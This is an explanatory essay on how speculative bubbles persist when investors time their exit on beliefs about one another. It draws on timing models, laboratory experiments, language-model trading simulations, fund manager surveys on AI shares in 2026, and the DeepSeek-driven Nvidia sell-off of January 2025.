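Now consider an investor who is about to sell. The price hasn't broken yet, so less than a share κ of the informed investors can have noticed before this one. The overpricing must therefore have begun within the ηκ years before this investor noticed. The price breaks at this very moment only if it began at the far end of that window. If λ is the chance per year that a justified boom turns into an overpriced one, the chance of a break is

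h = λ / (1 − e^(−ληκ))

For small λ this is close to 1/(ηκ), because the starting date is then almost equally likely to lie anywhere in the window. Putting h into the selling rule gives

fall when the price breaks = (g − r) × (1 − e^(−ληκ)) / λ, or roughly (g − r) × ηκ

Suppose that λ is 0.05, κ is 0.5 and awareness takes two years to spread. The window is then one year long and h is 1.03 a year, or about 2% a week. Dividing 0.30 by 1.03 gives a fall of 29%. When the potential fall is that large, staying in the market for one more week earns an extra 0.58% but carries a 2% chance of losing 29%, an average loss of about 0.58%. The bubble share reaches 29% after 1.15 years. Half the informed investors have noticed the bubble after one year, so each waits 0.15 years, or just under two months, between noticing and selling.

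An investor who has only just noticed the overpricing faces less danger, because it may have begun recently. In this example, their expected loss from holding is about 26% a year, less than the 30% extra growth, so it pays to hold.

The same formulas give these results for other speeds of awareness:

| Years for all informed investors to notice | Wait between noticing and selling | Price breaks, years after t₀ | Fall |
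|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under two weeks | 0.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 2 months | 1.2 | 29% |
| 3 | 5 months | 1.9 | 43% |
| 4 | 10 months | 2.8 | 57% |
| 6 | 3 years | 6.0 | 84% |

The boom lasts longer when awareness spreads more slowly, for two reasons. It takes more time for enough investors to notice, and each of them waits longer, since a wider window makes a break in any given week less likely. In the last row, the price breaks only when every informed investor knows it is too high. If awareness took more than about 7.3 years to spread, the formula would give a fall of more than 100%. That means informed selling would never break the price, and the boom would continue until something else ended it.

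Giving enthusiasts more money has the same effect as slowing the spread of awareness, because κ and η enter the formulas only as a product. If half as many informed sellers were enough to make the price collapse, awareness could take twice as long to spread and the price would fall by the same amount.

With awareness spread over four years, cutting extra growth from 30% to 10% a year also shortens each investor's wait from ten months to little more than one, so a slowing boom is much more fragile than a fast one. A higher safe interest rate reduces extra growth if the share price keeps rising at the same pace. If it cuts extra growth from 30% to 25%, the break comes after 2.6 years instead of 2.8. Higher interest rates can therefore shorten a boom by leading informed investors to sell sooner, even if nobody changes their mind about the technology.

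### Everyone knows, but not everyone knows that everyone knows

Informed investors want to sell before one another, but this doesn't reduce their waiting time to zero. If they all sell a little sooner, the bubble bursts sooner and has less time to grow, so the price falls less and staying invested is less risky. The waiting time stops shrinking when the smaller fall exactly offsets the temptation to sell before the others.

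The overpricing also never becomes common knowledge before the break. Suppose awareness that the share is overpriced takes two years to spread to all the informed investors. The last to notice would think they might be the first, as Caballero explains in his lecture slides, so it would take four years for everyone to know that everyone knew. Each further level of knowing about others' knowledge would take another two years. In the example the price breaks after 1.15 years, before all the informed investors even know that the share is overpriced.

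An investor in this model can hold a share without being optimistic about it. The investor stays in because of beliefs about how many others have noticed the overpricing and when they will sell. This is one of the purest cases of higher-order beliefs affecting a price. As Levin points out, informed investors profit from their own failure to coordinate, and those profits come from the enthusiasts.

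Informed investors can also bet against shares they don't own. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and they pay to keep the position open. Caballero sets out a companion model by Abreu and Brunnermeier in which informed investors start with no position and must pay this cost if they short. They wait until the chance of a correction, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost. If a share is 30% overpriced and a short position costs 15% of its price a year, shorting is worthwhile only once the chance of a correction exceeds about 50% a year.

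Abreu and Brunnermeier use the term "synchronisation risk" for the danger of trading before enough others do. In the companion model, this risk delays buyers of underpriced shares just as it delays sellers of overpriced ones. The number of sellers needed to bring the price down shrinks over time because some of the enthusiasts lose confidence.

### News that reveals nothing, and sell-offs that fail

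The investors in the basic model all want to know when the others will sell. They can learn this from a public event, even if it contains no information about the company. Abreu and Brunnermeier add such events to the model at random times and assume that only investors who have known about the overpricing for some time watch for them. They then study the case in which each investor expects the others to sell whenever such an event occurs.

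An event that brings no news about value can break the price by giving informed investors a common time to sell. Suppose that awareness of the overpricing spreads over four years, that half the informed investors must sell to break the price, and that investors respond to an event if they became aware at least three months before it. An event two and a half years after t₀ then prompts 56% of them to sell, and the price breaks. If such events are rare, the price would otherwise have held for about four more months.

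If the event instead comes only one and a half years after t₀, just 31% of the informed investors sell, too few to bring the price down. Everyone learns from this that the overpricing is more recent than many had feared. Those who sold, including those who did so before the event, buy their shares back. For roughly the next half-year, unless another event occurs, no informed investor sells, because each knows that too few of the others are ready to sell.

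The failed sell-off therefore undoes the early selling and, for a time, removes the danger that informed investors will end the boom. It doesn't make the boom last longer than it would have without the event, since the final date in this version of the model stays the same.

A sudden fall in the share price can serve as the event. Selling is then riskier, because an investor who sells after the drop gets the lower price and must buy back at the full price if the market recovers. Only investors who have long known the shares are overpriced will take that risk. If they sell and the market recovers anyway, investors become more cautious about selling at the next drop, especially if it comes soon. On this account, a market that has recovered quickly from one scare is less likely to crash after another soon afterwards, but the recovery is not evidence that the price was right.

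A date that everyone knows in advance can't coordinate selling in this way. If all the informed investors planned to sell on a particular Friday, each would do better to sell on the Thursday, and the plan would collapse. Surprise events coordinate selling only if investors expect each other to respond, so the theory can't predict which kinds of news will matter. Abreu and Brunnermeier give the example of American trade figures, which moved share prices in the 1980s. In the late 1990s investors ignored those figures and paid close attention to what Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said.

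### Laboratory tests of the waiting game

An experimenter can choose t₀, which nobody can observe in a real market. Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008), in *Clock Games*, had 192 students at Berkeley play a version of the model in groups of six. The price of an asset started at 1 and rose 2% in each period of about half a second. In each period there was a 1% chance that the asset's true value would stop growing. Some time after it stopped, each trader received a message that the price was now above the true value. The round ended when three of the six had sold. Those three received their selling price, and the others received only the true value.

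Brunnermeier and Morgan ran three versions. In the first, the messages arrived at random over 90 periods, and in the second over 50. The third also used 90 periods, but traders could see each sale as it happened. Groups played 45 rounds, except in one session that was cut short at 35. The table uses only rounds 21 onwards, when behaviour had settled. All figures are in periods.

| | Messages over 90 periods | Messages over 50 periods | Messages over 90 periods, sales visible |
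|---|---|---|---|
| Length of bubble, theory | 62 | 26 | 28 |
| Length of bubble, observed | 43 | 26 | 32 |
| Wait after the message, theory | 23 | 5 | 14 (first seller) |
| Wait of first seller, observed | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Wait of third seller, observed | 12 | 7 | not comparable |
| Gap between first and second sale, theory | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Gap between first and second sale, observed | 23 | 19 | 4 |

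The main prediction held. People kept the asset after learning that it was overpriced, and they kept it longer when awareness spread more slowly. When they could see each other's sales, the first seller still waited, but the others then rushed to sell.

But the students sold sooner than the theory predicts. The observed waits are somewhat too short because they leave out people who were still waiting when the round ended. After correcting for this, Brunnermeier and Morgan estimate a wait of about 17 periods in the first version, still below the predicted 23. In more than a tenth of that version's rounds, three people had sold before the asset was overpriced at all. Students also sold sooner after the message when the overpricing began late and the price was already high, which in theory should have made no difference. Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that some were locking in a gain they thought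 was good enough.

Anxiety may also have contributed. *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments* reports related experiments in which people who had to decide as the price rose sold sooner than people who committed to a selling time beforehand. A model in which anxiety grows after the message arrives reproduces this pattern. If professional investors behave similarly, the worked example overstates how long they wait and how far the price falls.

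In a clock game, traders may be confused about what the asset is worth. Moinas and Pouget (2012), in *The Bubble Game*, removed that confusion by using an asset that everyone knew was worthless. Three traders were offered the asset in turn, without being told their position, and the price rose tenfold at each step. A trader who refused to buy kept 1 euro. One who bought and resold ended with 10 euros, and one who bought but couldn't resell ended with nothing. The experimenters financed the rest of the price, so nobody could lose more than 1 euro.

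Traders could infer something about their place in the sequence from the price. When the opening price had no upper limit, a trader offered the asset at 1 or 10 could be sure of not being last. At any higher price, the chance of being last was four in seven. The 234 students in Toulouse each played once, some with a limit on the opening price and some without. In the version without a limit, everyone who was sure of not being last bought, and so did 54% of those who might have been last. Given how often others bought, buying at the higher prices returned about 2.30 euros on average, compared with 1 euro for refusing, so it was reasonable to gamble that the next person would buy the worthless asset.

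In theory, a limit on the price should stop this trade completely. Whoever is offered the asset at the highest possible price must be last, so they should refuse it. The trader before them should expect that refusal and also refuse, and so on back to the first trader. Yet in the versions with a price limit, 77% of the students offered the asset at 1 or 10 bought it. They were more willing to buy when it took more steps of reasoning to reach the limit. Of the 29 who knew they were last, only three bought.

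The students therefore rarely misunderstood the asset itself, but their beliefs about other people's reasoning departed from the theory. Moinas and Pouget compared several explanations and found that the data best fitted one in which people make some mistakes and expect others to make them too. Repeating the game and running it with executive MBA students did not eliminate the speculation. The experiment is the clearest evidence in this group that the hope of reselling can support a price by itself, but the stakes were tiny and the experimenters set the price path.

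### AI traders that write down their reasons

Researchers can study language models as traders by reading their notes, whereas they can't read human traders' minds. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) set up markets in which language models traded a share for 20 rounds. They tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025, and each market contained either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies each of two. The share paid an average dividend of 0.70 a round, cash earned 5%, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. The fundamental value was therefore always 14, as the models' instructions stated.

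Average prices nevertheless rose above 14 in the early rounds and later came back down. Results varied widely by model. DeepSeek V3 traded almost exactly at 14, while in markets made up of Meta's Llama 3.1 the price was typically off by nearly 11. The newer Llama 3.3 also traded very close to 14.

Ouyang and Sui had another language model score the traders' written plans and lessons from 0 to 1 for each of twenty motives. When the price was above 14, the score for synchronisation risk was higher by 0.047 in the lessons and 0.040 in the plans. The score for knowingly buying an overpriced share to resell it rose much more, by about 0.2 in both. During bubbles, then, the traders wrote slightly more about the problem of timing their exit, but other motives were much more prominent.

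A further experiment weakens the case that synchronisation risk caused the bubbles. Ouyang and Sui added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each motive and measured the effect on the market. Encouraging traders to ride a bubble raised the outcome, which appears to be the average price, from 17.0 to 22.0. The outcome was 16.8 when instructions encouraged attention to synchronisation risk and 16.9 when they discouraged it. The models' training text also included finance textbooks, so their notes may partly repeat well-known theories of bubbles.

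More reasoning does not reliably stop AI traders from speculating. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested one small model, Qwen3-14B, with its written reasoning switched on and off. Speculative bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 runs without it. Even so, about 90% of the traders without reasoning had biased expectations. Ouyang and Sui cite an experiment by Cartea and colleagues in which more reasoning reduced speculation in a bubble game but did not end it. The effect evidently depends on the model and the market.

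In the timing model, the most important trait of AI investors may be how quickly they notice overpricing. If they rely on the same data, as Danielsson and Uthemann suppose, they may all notice an overpriced share at about the same time. In the worked example, if awareness spread among investors over one year instead of four, the price would fall by 15% instead of 57%. Shared information would then make bubbles shorter and smaller, though in a global game it can make funding less predictable.

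### Hedge funds in the dot-com boom

The boom in internet shares that peaked in early 2000 is the model's most natural test outside the laboratory. Hedge funds, which invest for wealthy clients and institutions and can sell short, resemble the model's informed investors. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund and held technology shares he thought were overvalued. He explained why the fund hadn't sold sooner by comparing the boom to a baseball game, which has nine innings: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses.

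Julian Robertson's Tiger fund, by contrast, refused to buy technology shares. Its returns fell so far behind the booming market's that it closed. Informed investors in the basic model don't face this danger, because they trade their own money and can wait. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that adding a penalty for managers who trail a rising market would matter for realistic numerical estimates but would not change the structure of the results. Fear of such a penalty may also have kept Druckenmiller invested.

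Two managers illustrate the idea but are too few to generalize from. Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel (2004) studied the shareholdings of a wider group of hedge funds. They found that the funds held technology shares during the boom and reduced their holdings of individual stocks before those stocks peaked. This fits investors who meant to profit from the boom and sell before it ended. Belief in the technology alone would explain why the funds held the shares, but not why they sold at the right time.

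Other kinds of skill could produce the same record. A fund might follow price trends and sell when they weaken, or value companies more accurately than its rivals, without any theory of what other investors know. Determining whether a fund thought shares were overpriced while it owned them would require knowing its reasons at the time, which holdings don't show.

### Objections to the model

Until it collapses, the price in the model rises at a fixed rate however much the informed investors sell. In a real market, heavy selling would slow the rise and warn everyone else. Abreu and Brunnermeier accept that if the price moved smoothly with sales, investors could work out t₀ immediately. They expect their main results to hold in a fuller model where random trading hides the sales, but they did not build one.

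A second objection is that informed investors can get out at high prices only because enthusiasts keep buying, and the model simply assumes that the enthusiasts exist. A later version of the model answers both objections. All its investors are rational, and their growing wealth pushes up the price as they invest it. Random fluctuations make it hard to infer from the price how many have begun to sell. Riding the bubble is still worthwhile if the price grows fast enough and the chance of getting out in time is high enough, and more noise raises that chance. A bubble can therefore occur without irrational investors, but it needs a steady flow of new money and enough noise in the price to conceal selling.

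How long investors wait to sell depends on how well they can hide their sales. Brunnermeier and Morgan show that when traders can see each other's sales, the first sale sets off all the others. In a very large market of this kind, someone is always about to sell, so the theoretical waiting time falls to zero. In real markets, sales are partly visible. The model should fit best where investors can reduce large holdings quietly, and worst where one well-known holder's exit becomes public at once.

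The quantities in the formulas are also hard to measure. A fall of 29% after 1.15 years could mean that awareness spreads over two years and half the informed investors must sell to burst the bubble, or that it spreads over four years and a quarter must sell. Nobody knows either number for AI shares, or whether a date t₀ has passed. The worked figures show how the parts of the model interact, but they are not a forecast.

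Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that informed investors all agree, once they have noticed, that the share is overpriced. Professionals disagree about AI. Abreu and Brunnermeier reply that disagreement would make it even harder for investors to sell together, which would strengthen their conclusion. But disagreement can also produce a bubble on its own, without any timing problem.

Caballero describes a rival theory, which goes back to work by Edward Miller in 1977 and by Michael Harrison and David Kreps in 1978. When optimists and pessimists are equally numerous, their disagreement need not raise the price, because the pessimists' short sales can offset the optimists' purchases. If short selling is impossible, the pessimists can only stay out of the market, and the optimists set the price. When new optimists keep arriving, current optimists can also expect to sell to them later,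 and will pay extra for the chance to do so.

The chance to resell can add a lot to a share's price. Suppose a share currently pays a dividend of 1, dividends will on average stay at that level, and the interest rate is 10%. The share is worth 10. At every date, optimists expect the next dividend to be 2% higher, with no further growth on average after that. An optimist who had to keep the share forever would pay 10.20. One who can resell it to next year's optimists, who will again expect 2% growth, will pay 12.75. Buyers then knowingly pay more than anyone's estimate of the present value of the share's future dividends.

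Both theories predict that people will buy shares for more than they think the dividends are worth, so finding such buyers in a survey would not show which theory is right. The buyers' plans for selling would be better evidence. In the disagreement theory, an owner expects to find a more optimistic buyer and has no need to sell before a crash. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory, the owner expects a crash and tries to guess how many other owners also plan to sell before it.

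## What fund managers and other investors say about each other

Investors' plans for selling are hard to infer from prices, but American investors have answered questions about them in the economist Robert Shiller's surveys for more than twenty years. *Speculating on Higher Order Beliefs* (Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan, 2024) analyses the answers from July 2001 to April 2023, a period with 6,688 replies from individuals and 5,591 from institutions. Each month a survey firm mails questionnaires to 500 high-income households and 500 investment managers and advisers, hoping for 20 to 50 replies from each group.

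### Staying invested while expecting a fall

One survey question describes an investor who expects share prices to drop substantially in the end but advises being "relatively heavily invested" for now because prices will probably rise for a while. On average, 35% of individuals and 33% of institutions said this was their own view. About as many held the opposite view, expecting an eventual rise but advising caution until prices had fallen further. Few respondents agreed with both statements, so roughly six in ten advised a position that went against their own long-run forecast. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan conclude that this kind of speculation is the norm in the American stock market.

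The question doesn't mention other investors, however. Someone might expect another good year because profits are still growing, and then a fall in the next recession. Agreeing with the statement shows that a respondent intends to get out in time, but not what they believe anyone else thinks. Respondents are also giving advice, which may differ from what they do with their own money.

Two other questions do mention other people. One asks whether many people are showing great optimism about shares and whether the respondent must be careful not to be influenced by them. The other asks the same about pessimism. Among individuals, 59% agreed about optimism and 62% about pessimism, so many agreed with both. Each question combines two claims, which makes a single answer hard to interpret. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan therefore subtract the pessimism answer from the optimism answer and use the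 difference to measure how over-optimistic respondents think others are. Respondents who score high on this measure are more likely to call shares overpriced, which supports this interpretation.

The table shows how expected returns change when the measure rises by one point. A one-point rise is large, equal to every respondent moving from "no opinion" to agreeing that others are very optimistic. Returns are in percentage points above the return on safe government bills.

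| Expected return over the next | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing different months | +1.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Comparing people in the same month | about 0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

The first row fits the idea of riding a bubble. In months when respondents think others are too optimistic, they expect shares to rise over the next month but to be lower within a year. The second row doesn't fit that idea, because within any one month, the respondents who see the most optimism in others are no more hopeful than anyone else about the next month and are gloomier about the following year.

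Economic news may explain the difference, because it reaches everyone in the same month. After good news, respondents report more optimism in others and expect a better month ahead but a worse year. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan take this to mean that investors think other people overreact to news and will keep doing so for a while. That is plausible, but respondents might instead have learnt from experience that prices tend to keep moving in one direction before they reverse, without having a view of why.

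Some evidence suggests that investors trade on these short-term expectations. Funds and other buyers held more Dow Jones futures, contracts that gain when the index rises, in quarters when respondents expected a good month. One-month expectations account for 24% of the variation in these holdings, and twelve-month expectations for almost none. For futures on the broader S&P 500 index, the two figures are much closer, at 16% and 13%. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan can't match the survey respondents to the traders.

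Following the respondents' timing would have lost money. A strategy that each month bet on or against the market in proportion to their average one-month forecast had a Sharpe ratio of −0.29. (The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the safe rate by the variability of returns, so a negative number means that the investor would have done better in safe bills.)

### Speculators who each think the others are naive

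These losses fit poorly with the bubble-timing model, in which informed investors who hold overpriced shares profit at the expense of enthusiasts. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan built a different model, in which speculators are wrong about who the enthusiasts are.

Investors in this model judge the company correctly on average. But speculators believe that everybody else simply buys on fundamental value and overestimates how long good times will last. Suppose that good news raises the value of a share from 100 to 110. Speculators expect naive buyers to push the price to 120, and then see it reach only 114. The true reason is that the other investors are not so naive. The speculators conclude instead that the others have not yet taken in all the good news, and they buy in order to profit from the remaining rise. Their own buying is what lifted the price above 110. The further rise never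 comes, and the price falls back. (The numbers are invented, but the steps are those of the model.)

Speculators in the model can also be more sophisticated. A level-1 speculator thinks that everyone else trades on fundamental value, a level-2 speculator thinks that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Speculators at every level believe they are one step ahead of the market, but the people they trade against are one step ahead of them. Overpricing shrinks as the level rises, and it disappears if speculators can reason without limit. In Allen and colleagues' beauty contest, by contrast, prices are biased towards public information even though traders can reason without limit.

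If AI investors behave like this, AI shares could be overpriced even though investors on average judge the technology correctly, because each buyer thinks other investors are the over-optimistic ones. Actual over-optimism about the technology would add to the effect, so the higher-order explanation and plain optimism could both be true. However, Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan designed the model to reproduce the survey answers, so its match with them is not an independent test. Moinas and Pouget's bubble-game experiments offer some separate support, because the explanation that best fitted the results was also one in which people expect others to make mistakes.

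### An experiment that changed what investors thought of each other

An investor who is optimistic about shares usually thinks others are too, so it is hard to tell which belief affects what the investor buys. In *Higher-Order Beliefs and Risky Asset Holdings*, Gorodnichenko and Yin (2024) tried to separate the two with a randomised experiment on 2,151 employed American investors from an online panel.

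In November 2023, participants forecast how the S&P 500 would perform over the year to September 2024 and estimated what other investors expected. One group then read that company earnings had grown by only about 2% in the past year, compared with a usual 7.5%. A second group read that other participants expected the index to return 3.21%, well below its recent average of about 9%. A control group read neither message. Three months later, the participants reported what they owned.

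Both messages changed both beliefs, but the news about earnings changed people's own forecasts more, and the news about other participants changed their beliefs about others' forecasts more. Gorodnichenko and Yin used this difference to estimate the effect of each belief while holding the other fixed. When a person's own expected return rose by ten percentage points, the share of their wealth in risky assets rose by about 25 points, but that share fell by about 20 points when the return they thought others expected rose by ten points.

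People therefore moved away from the crowd. Gorodnichenko and Yin's explanation is that investors who learn that others are more optimistic than they had thought may conclude that this optimism has already pushed the price too high. Investors who could buy before others reacted would reason differently, but few participants thought they could. On average, participants believed that they took 15.5 days to act on important news and that other investors took 8.7 days. Only 22.5% thought they were faster than others.

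Learning what others believe also changes people's own beliefs, so it can lead them either to buy or to sell. Suppose a pessimistic message lowers a person's estimate of others' expectations by two points and the person's own forecast by one. On Gorodnichenko and Yin's estimates, the first change adds about 4 points to the share of wealth the person holds in risky assets and the second removes about 2.5, so the person buys. If the person's own forecast also falls by two points, the second change removes about 5 points and the person sells. Similarly, a report that other investors have lost faith in AI might lead some people to buy and others to sell, depending on how well informed they think those investors are.

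This result can be reconciled with the Shiller survey, where a third of respondents would stay in a market they expect to fall, because the two studies measured different things. Gorodnichenko and Yin measured what people think others believe now, which the price may already reflect. To gain from riding a bubble, an investor has to expect others to become more optimistic later. The results are also consistent where the studies are most comparable. Within a single month of the Shiller survey, people who thought others were more optimistic expected lower returns over the following year, which is a reason to hold fewer shares.

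The experiment's estimates are large but uncertain. When Gorodnichenko and Yin examined each belief without holding the other fixed, the effects fell to 8.9 and 7.4 points and were not statistically significant. The larger estimates depend on separating two beliefs that usually move together, and the experiment used only two messages to do this. The participants were also mostly small investors, with about $80,000 in shares on average, so they may be a poor guide to how professional fund managers behave.

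### Bank of America's fund manager survey in 2026

The questions in both studies were about the stock market as a whole. Bank of America surveys fund managers every month, and in 2026 many of its questions were about AI.

A manager is overweight in technology if their fund holds more of it than the benchmark against which clients judge the fund. The net overweight is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. If 50% hold more than the benchmark and 13% hold less, the net overweight is 37%. 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, explains that the figure is not the share of the managers' money in technology. If it falls from 37% to 12%, many managers have changed their position, but the figure doesn't show how large those changes were.

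The "most crowded trade" is the position that a manager thinks too many investors already hold, and they might all try to sell at once. In June 2026, 80% of managers named semiconductor shares, the highest figure for any trade in the survey's history, according to 卜's *高处不胜寒？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The figure rose to 82% in July, according to 中财网's *美银紧急示警* (2026).

| | What the answer measures | June | October | November |
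|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net overweight in technology | Managers' own positions | 26% | 37% | 12% |
| Cash, as a share of assets | Managers' own positions | 4.1% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Semiconductors are the most crowded trade | Belief about what others own | 80% | top answer | top answer |
| An AI bubble is the biggest tail risk | Opinion about markets | 28% | 23% | 34% |

(A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do a great deal of damage.)

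The question about crowded trades comes closest to measuring a higher-order belief, but it is about what other investors own, not what they think. A manager can also believe a trade is crowded without believing it is overpriced. In the June survey, only 9% thought share prices already fully reflected the benefits of AI. Most of these managers apparently thought the technology's merits could justify higher prices, which favours plain optimism as an explanation.

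In another June question, managers had to say which stage AI shares had reached, and 56% chose "boom", when a rally gathers strength and fear of missing out draws more people in. Another 21% chose "euphoria", when valuations become extreme. Managers who chose "boom" may therefore think others are buying because prices are rising, or they may just mean that prices have gone up a lot.

### October: heavily invested and divided about a bubble

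By October the net overweight in technology had reached 37%, the highest since August 2020. In the same survey, about 45% of managers expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, according to *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026) from the Chinese site 金融界. Many managers may have been holding shares they thought were heading for a crash, which can be rational if they expect to sell in time.

The totals don't establish this. A net overweight of 37% means that at least 37% of managers were overweight, and all of them could have been among the 42% who expected no bubble. To find bubble riders, we would need to know how each manager who expected a bubble had invested. Even then, a manager who expects a bubble to form in 2027 may think that shares are fairly priced today. The gap between 45% and 42% is also only about five of the 161 participants.

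Goldman Sachs data on hedge funds' actual positions in the same weeks, which 金融界 also reports, show that the funds had just sold more technology shares, on balance, than shares in any other sector. Yet the seven largest American technology companies made up a record 22% of the funds' exposure to American shares, compared with 14% in June. The funds were selling technology shares in general while concentrating their holdings in a few leading companies, and answers to a question about technology as a whole cannot show that difference.

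### November: expecting the spending to stop

*Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports that fund managers' net overweight in tech fell to 12% in November, the largest monthly drop since June 2006. The share of managers who expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months rose from 30% to 52%. In July, 61% had expected no such cut during 2026. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), from the hedge-fund news site HedgeCo, adds that 16% of managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020.

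One of these two questions about spending measures whether managers think companies should spend less, and the other measures whether they expect a hyperscaler to cut. The second is a prediction about other people's decisions, which matters to anyone who owns shares in chipmakers, whatever they think of AI, but it is not clearly a higher-order belief. A manager may expect cuts because executives will lose confidence, but also because AI is earning too little, borrowing costs too much or politicians will obstruct new data centres.

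Fear of a bubble also rose less than it appears. Each manager names only one biggest tail risk, so the share choosing one risk can rise because managers worry less about another. According to *Bank of America* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, 31% to 33% of managers named a disorderly rise in bond yields in September and October, but only 13% did in November. Between October and November, the share naming an AI bubble rose from 23% to 34%. A similar shift occurred in the spring, when the share naming a bubble rose from 5% to 28% in two months while the share naming geopolitical conflict fell from 44% to 12%. Some managers may have become more worried about AI, but others may only have stopped worrying about something else.

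Managers reduced their cash from 3.9% to 3.6% of assets and moved money towards bonds. Only 3% predicted a recession, and more were still overweight in technology than underweight. Managers who expected everyone else to sell would probably have raised cash, so this looks more like a loss of enthusiasm for one sector than a general fear of what other investors would do next. The managers did worry about lenders. When asked where a credit crisis was most likely to start, 38% named the bonds of AI hyperscalers and 30% named private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks.

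### How far to trust the answers

The November survey ran from the 6th to the 12th, after technology shares had been falling for weeks. A monthly survey can't establish whether managers sold because they had changed their minds or only changed their minds after prices fell. They may also have picked up their explanation, that data-centre spending would slow, from news reports about the fall.

The samples are small. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) gives 169 investors for the main results and 193 for the whole survey. Even if they were a random sample of fund managers, a figure of 34% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. The fall in the net overweight and the rise in expected spending cuts are too large to be due to chance, but the rise in the net overweight from 30% in September to 37% in October could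 be.

Michael Hartnett, the Bank of America strategist who runs the survey, acknowledged in July that it gives almost no direct indication of where the market will go, 许 reports in *夏季或是撤退良机，美银Hartnett：Mag7资本开支若遭削减，更广泛回调或难以避免*. He uses it to see how far investors agree, then recommends betting against them. In July he argued that their optimism rested on four shared assumptions, including that hyperscalers would not cut spending. When nearly everyone has already bought on the same assumption, few buyers remain, and many investors may sell if it proves false.

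Betting against a consensus in this way is a higher-order strategy, and publishing the survey may make such strategies more common. The published results publicly signal what investors hold and could in principle help them sell at the same time, as uninformative news events can in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. The 2026 results don't show that this happened.

None of the questions described here is about how capable investors think other investors expect AI to become, the belief that matters most to the higher-order explanation of the AI boom. Gorodnichenko and Yin's method would work well for studying it. Researchers could ask fund managers to forecast AI revenue in 2030 and to guess the average forecast, then tell a randomly chosen half the actual average and track what each half buys or sells over the next three months. If learning the average changed managers' trades even after accounting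 for any change in their own forecasts, that would be direct evidence that beliefs about other investors affect how much money goes into AI.

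## The DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, from $142 to $118 (24/7 Wall St., *Nvidia Just Suffered the Biggest Single-Day Loss of Any Stock in History*, 2025). The company lost roughly $590 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Most commentators blamed DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. But DeepSeek had published that cost a month earlier, and its newest model had been available for a week. As with EntreMed's shares in 1998, the price moved in response to facts that specialists already knew.

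### What investors could already have known

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in late December 2024, put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure covers only V3's official training and leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Because it is based on an assumed rent, the figure also doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its chips or staff. It excludes the further training that turned V3 into R1, the model that later caused the excitement.

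The figure was still far below the estimates that Taboga (2026) cites in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, which are $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The number of chip hours is plausible, although some analysts later doubted DeepSeek's claims. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size needs about 2.5 million hours. A technically trained investor could have made a similar check in December.

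On 20 January, DeepSeek (2025) released R1, a model that anyone could download, and said it performed on a par with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. VentureBeat reported that R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $60 for o1. Ben Thompson wrote about R1 the next day in the newsletter Stratechery. Fortune also covered DeepSeek that week, as Nusca (2025) noted after the crash.

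DeepSeek's audience then grew quickly. On Friday 24 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen praised R1 on X, according to Kowatek's *DeepSeek panic triggers tech stock sell-off as Chinese AI tops App Store*. That evening Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger and former investment analyst, was writing a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse* reports that only 35 people read it at first, before two well-known investors shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers. DeepSeek's app had been out since 10 January. On Sunday it became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, up from 31st a couple of days before, according to Economy Middle East.

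### Why prices moved on that Monday

Investors may have been slow to understand the news. The V3 report is long and technical, and what its cost figure means for Nvidia depends on how other AI companies respond. In Slope of Hope's *Another Sputnik Moment*, a trader describes reading about DeepSeek on Thursday night and buying options on Friday, at $0.75 each, that would pay off if Nvidia fell below $141. The trader sold the last of them after the crash for $20.80. Whoever sold those options on Friday evidently saw little risk of a crash, though one lucky trade is weak evidence.

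Social media posts give this explanation less support. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked 17 communities, from AI researchers to marine biologists, and found that R1's release set off a burst of discussion across a broad range of them at nearly the same time. However, Bluesky users are not a sample of investors, and people can post about a model long before anyone works out what it means for Nvidia.

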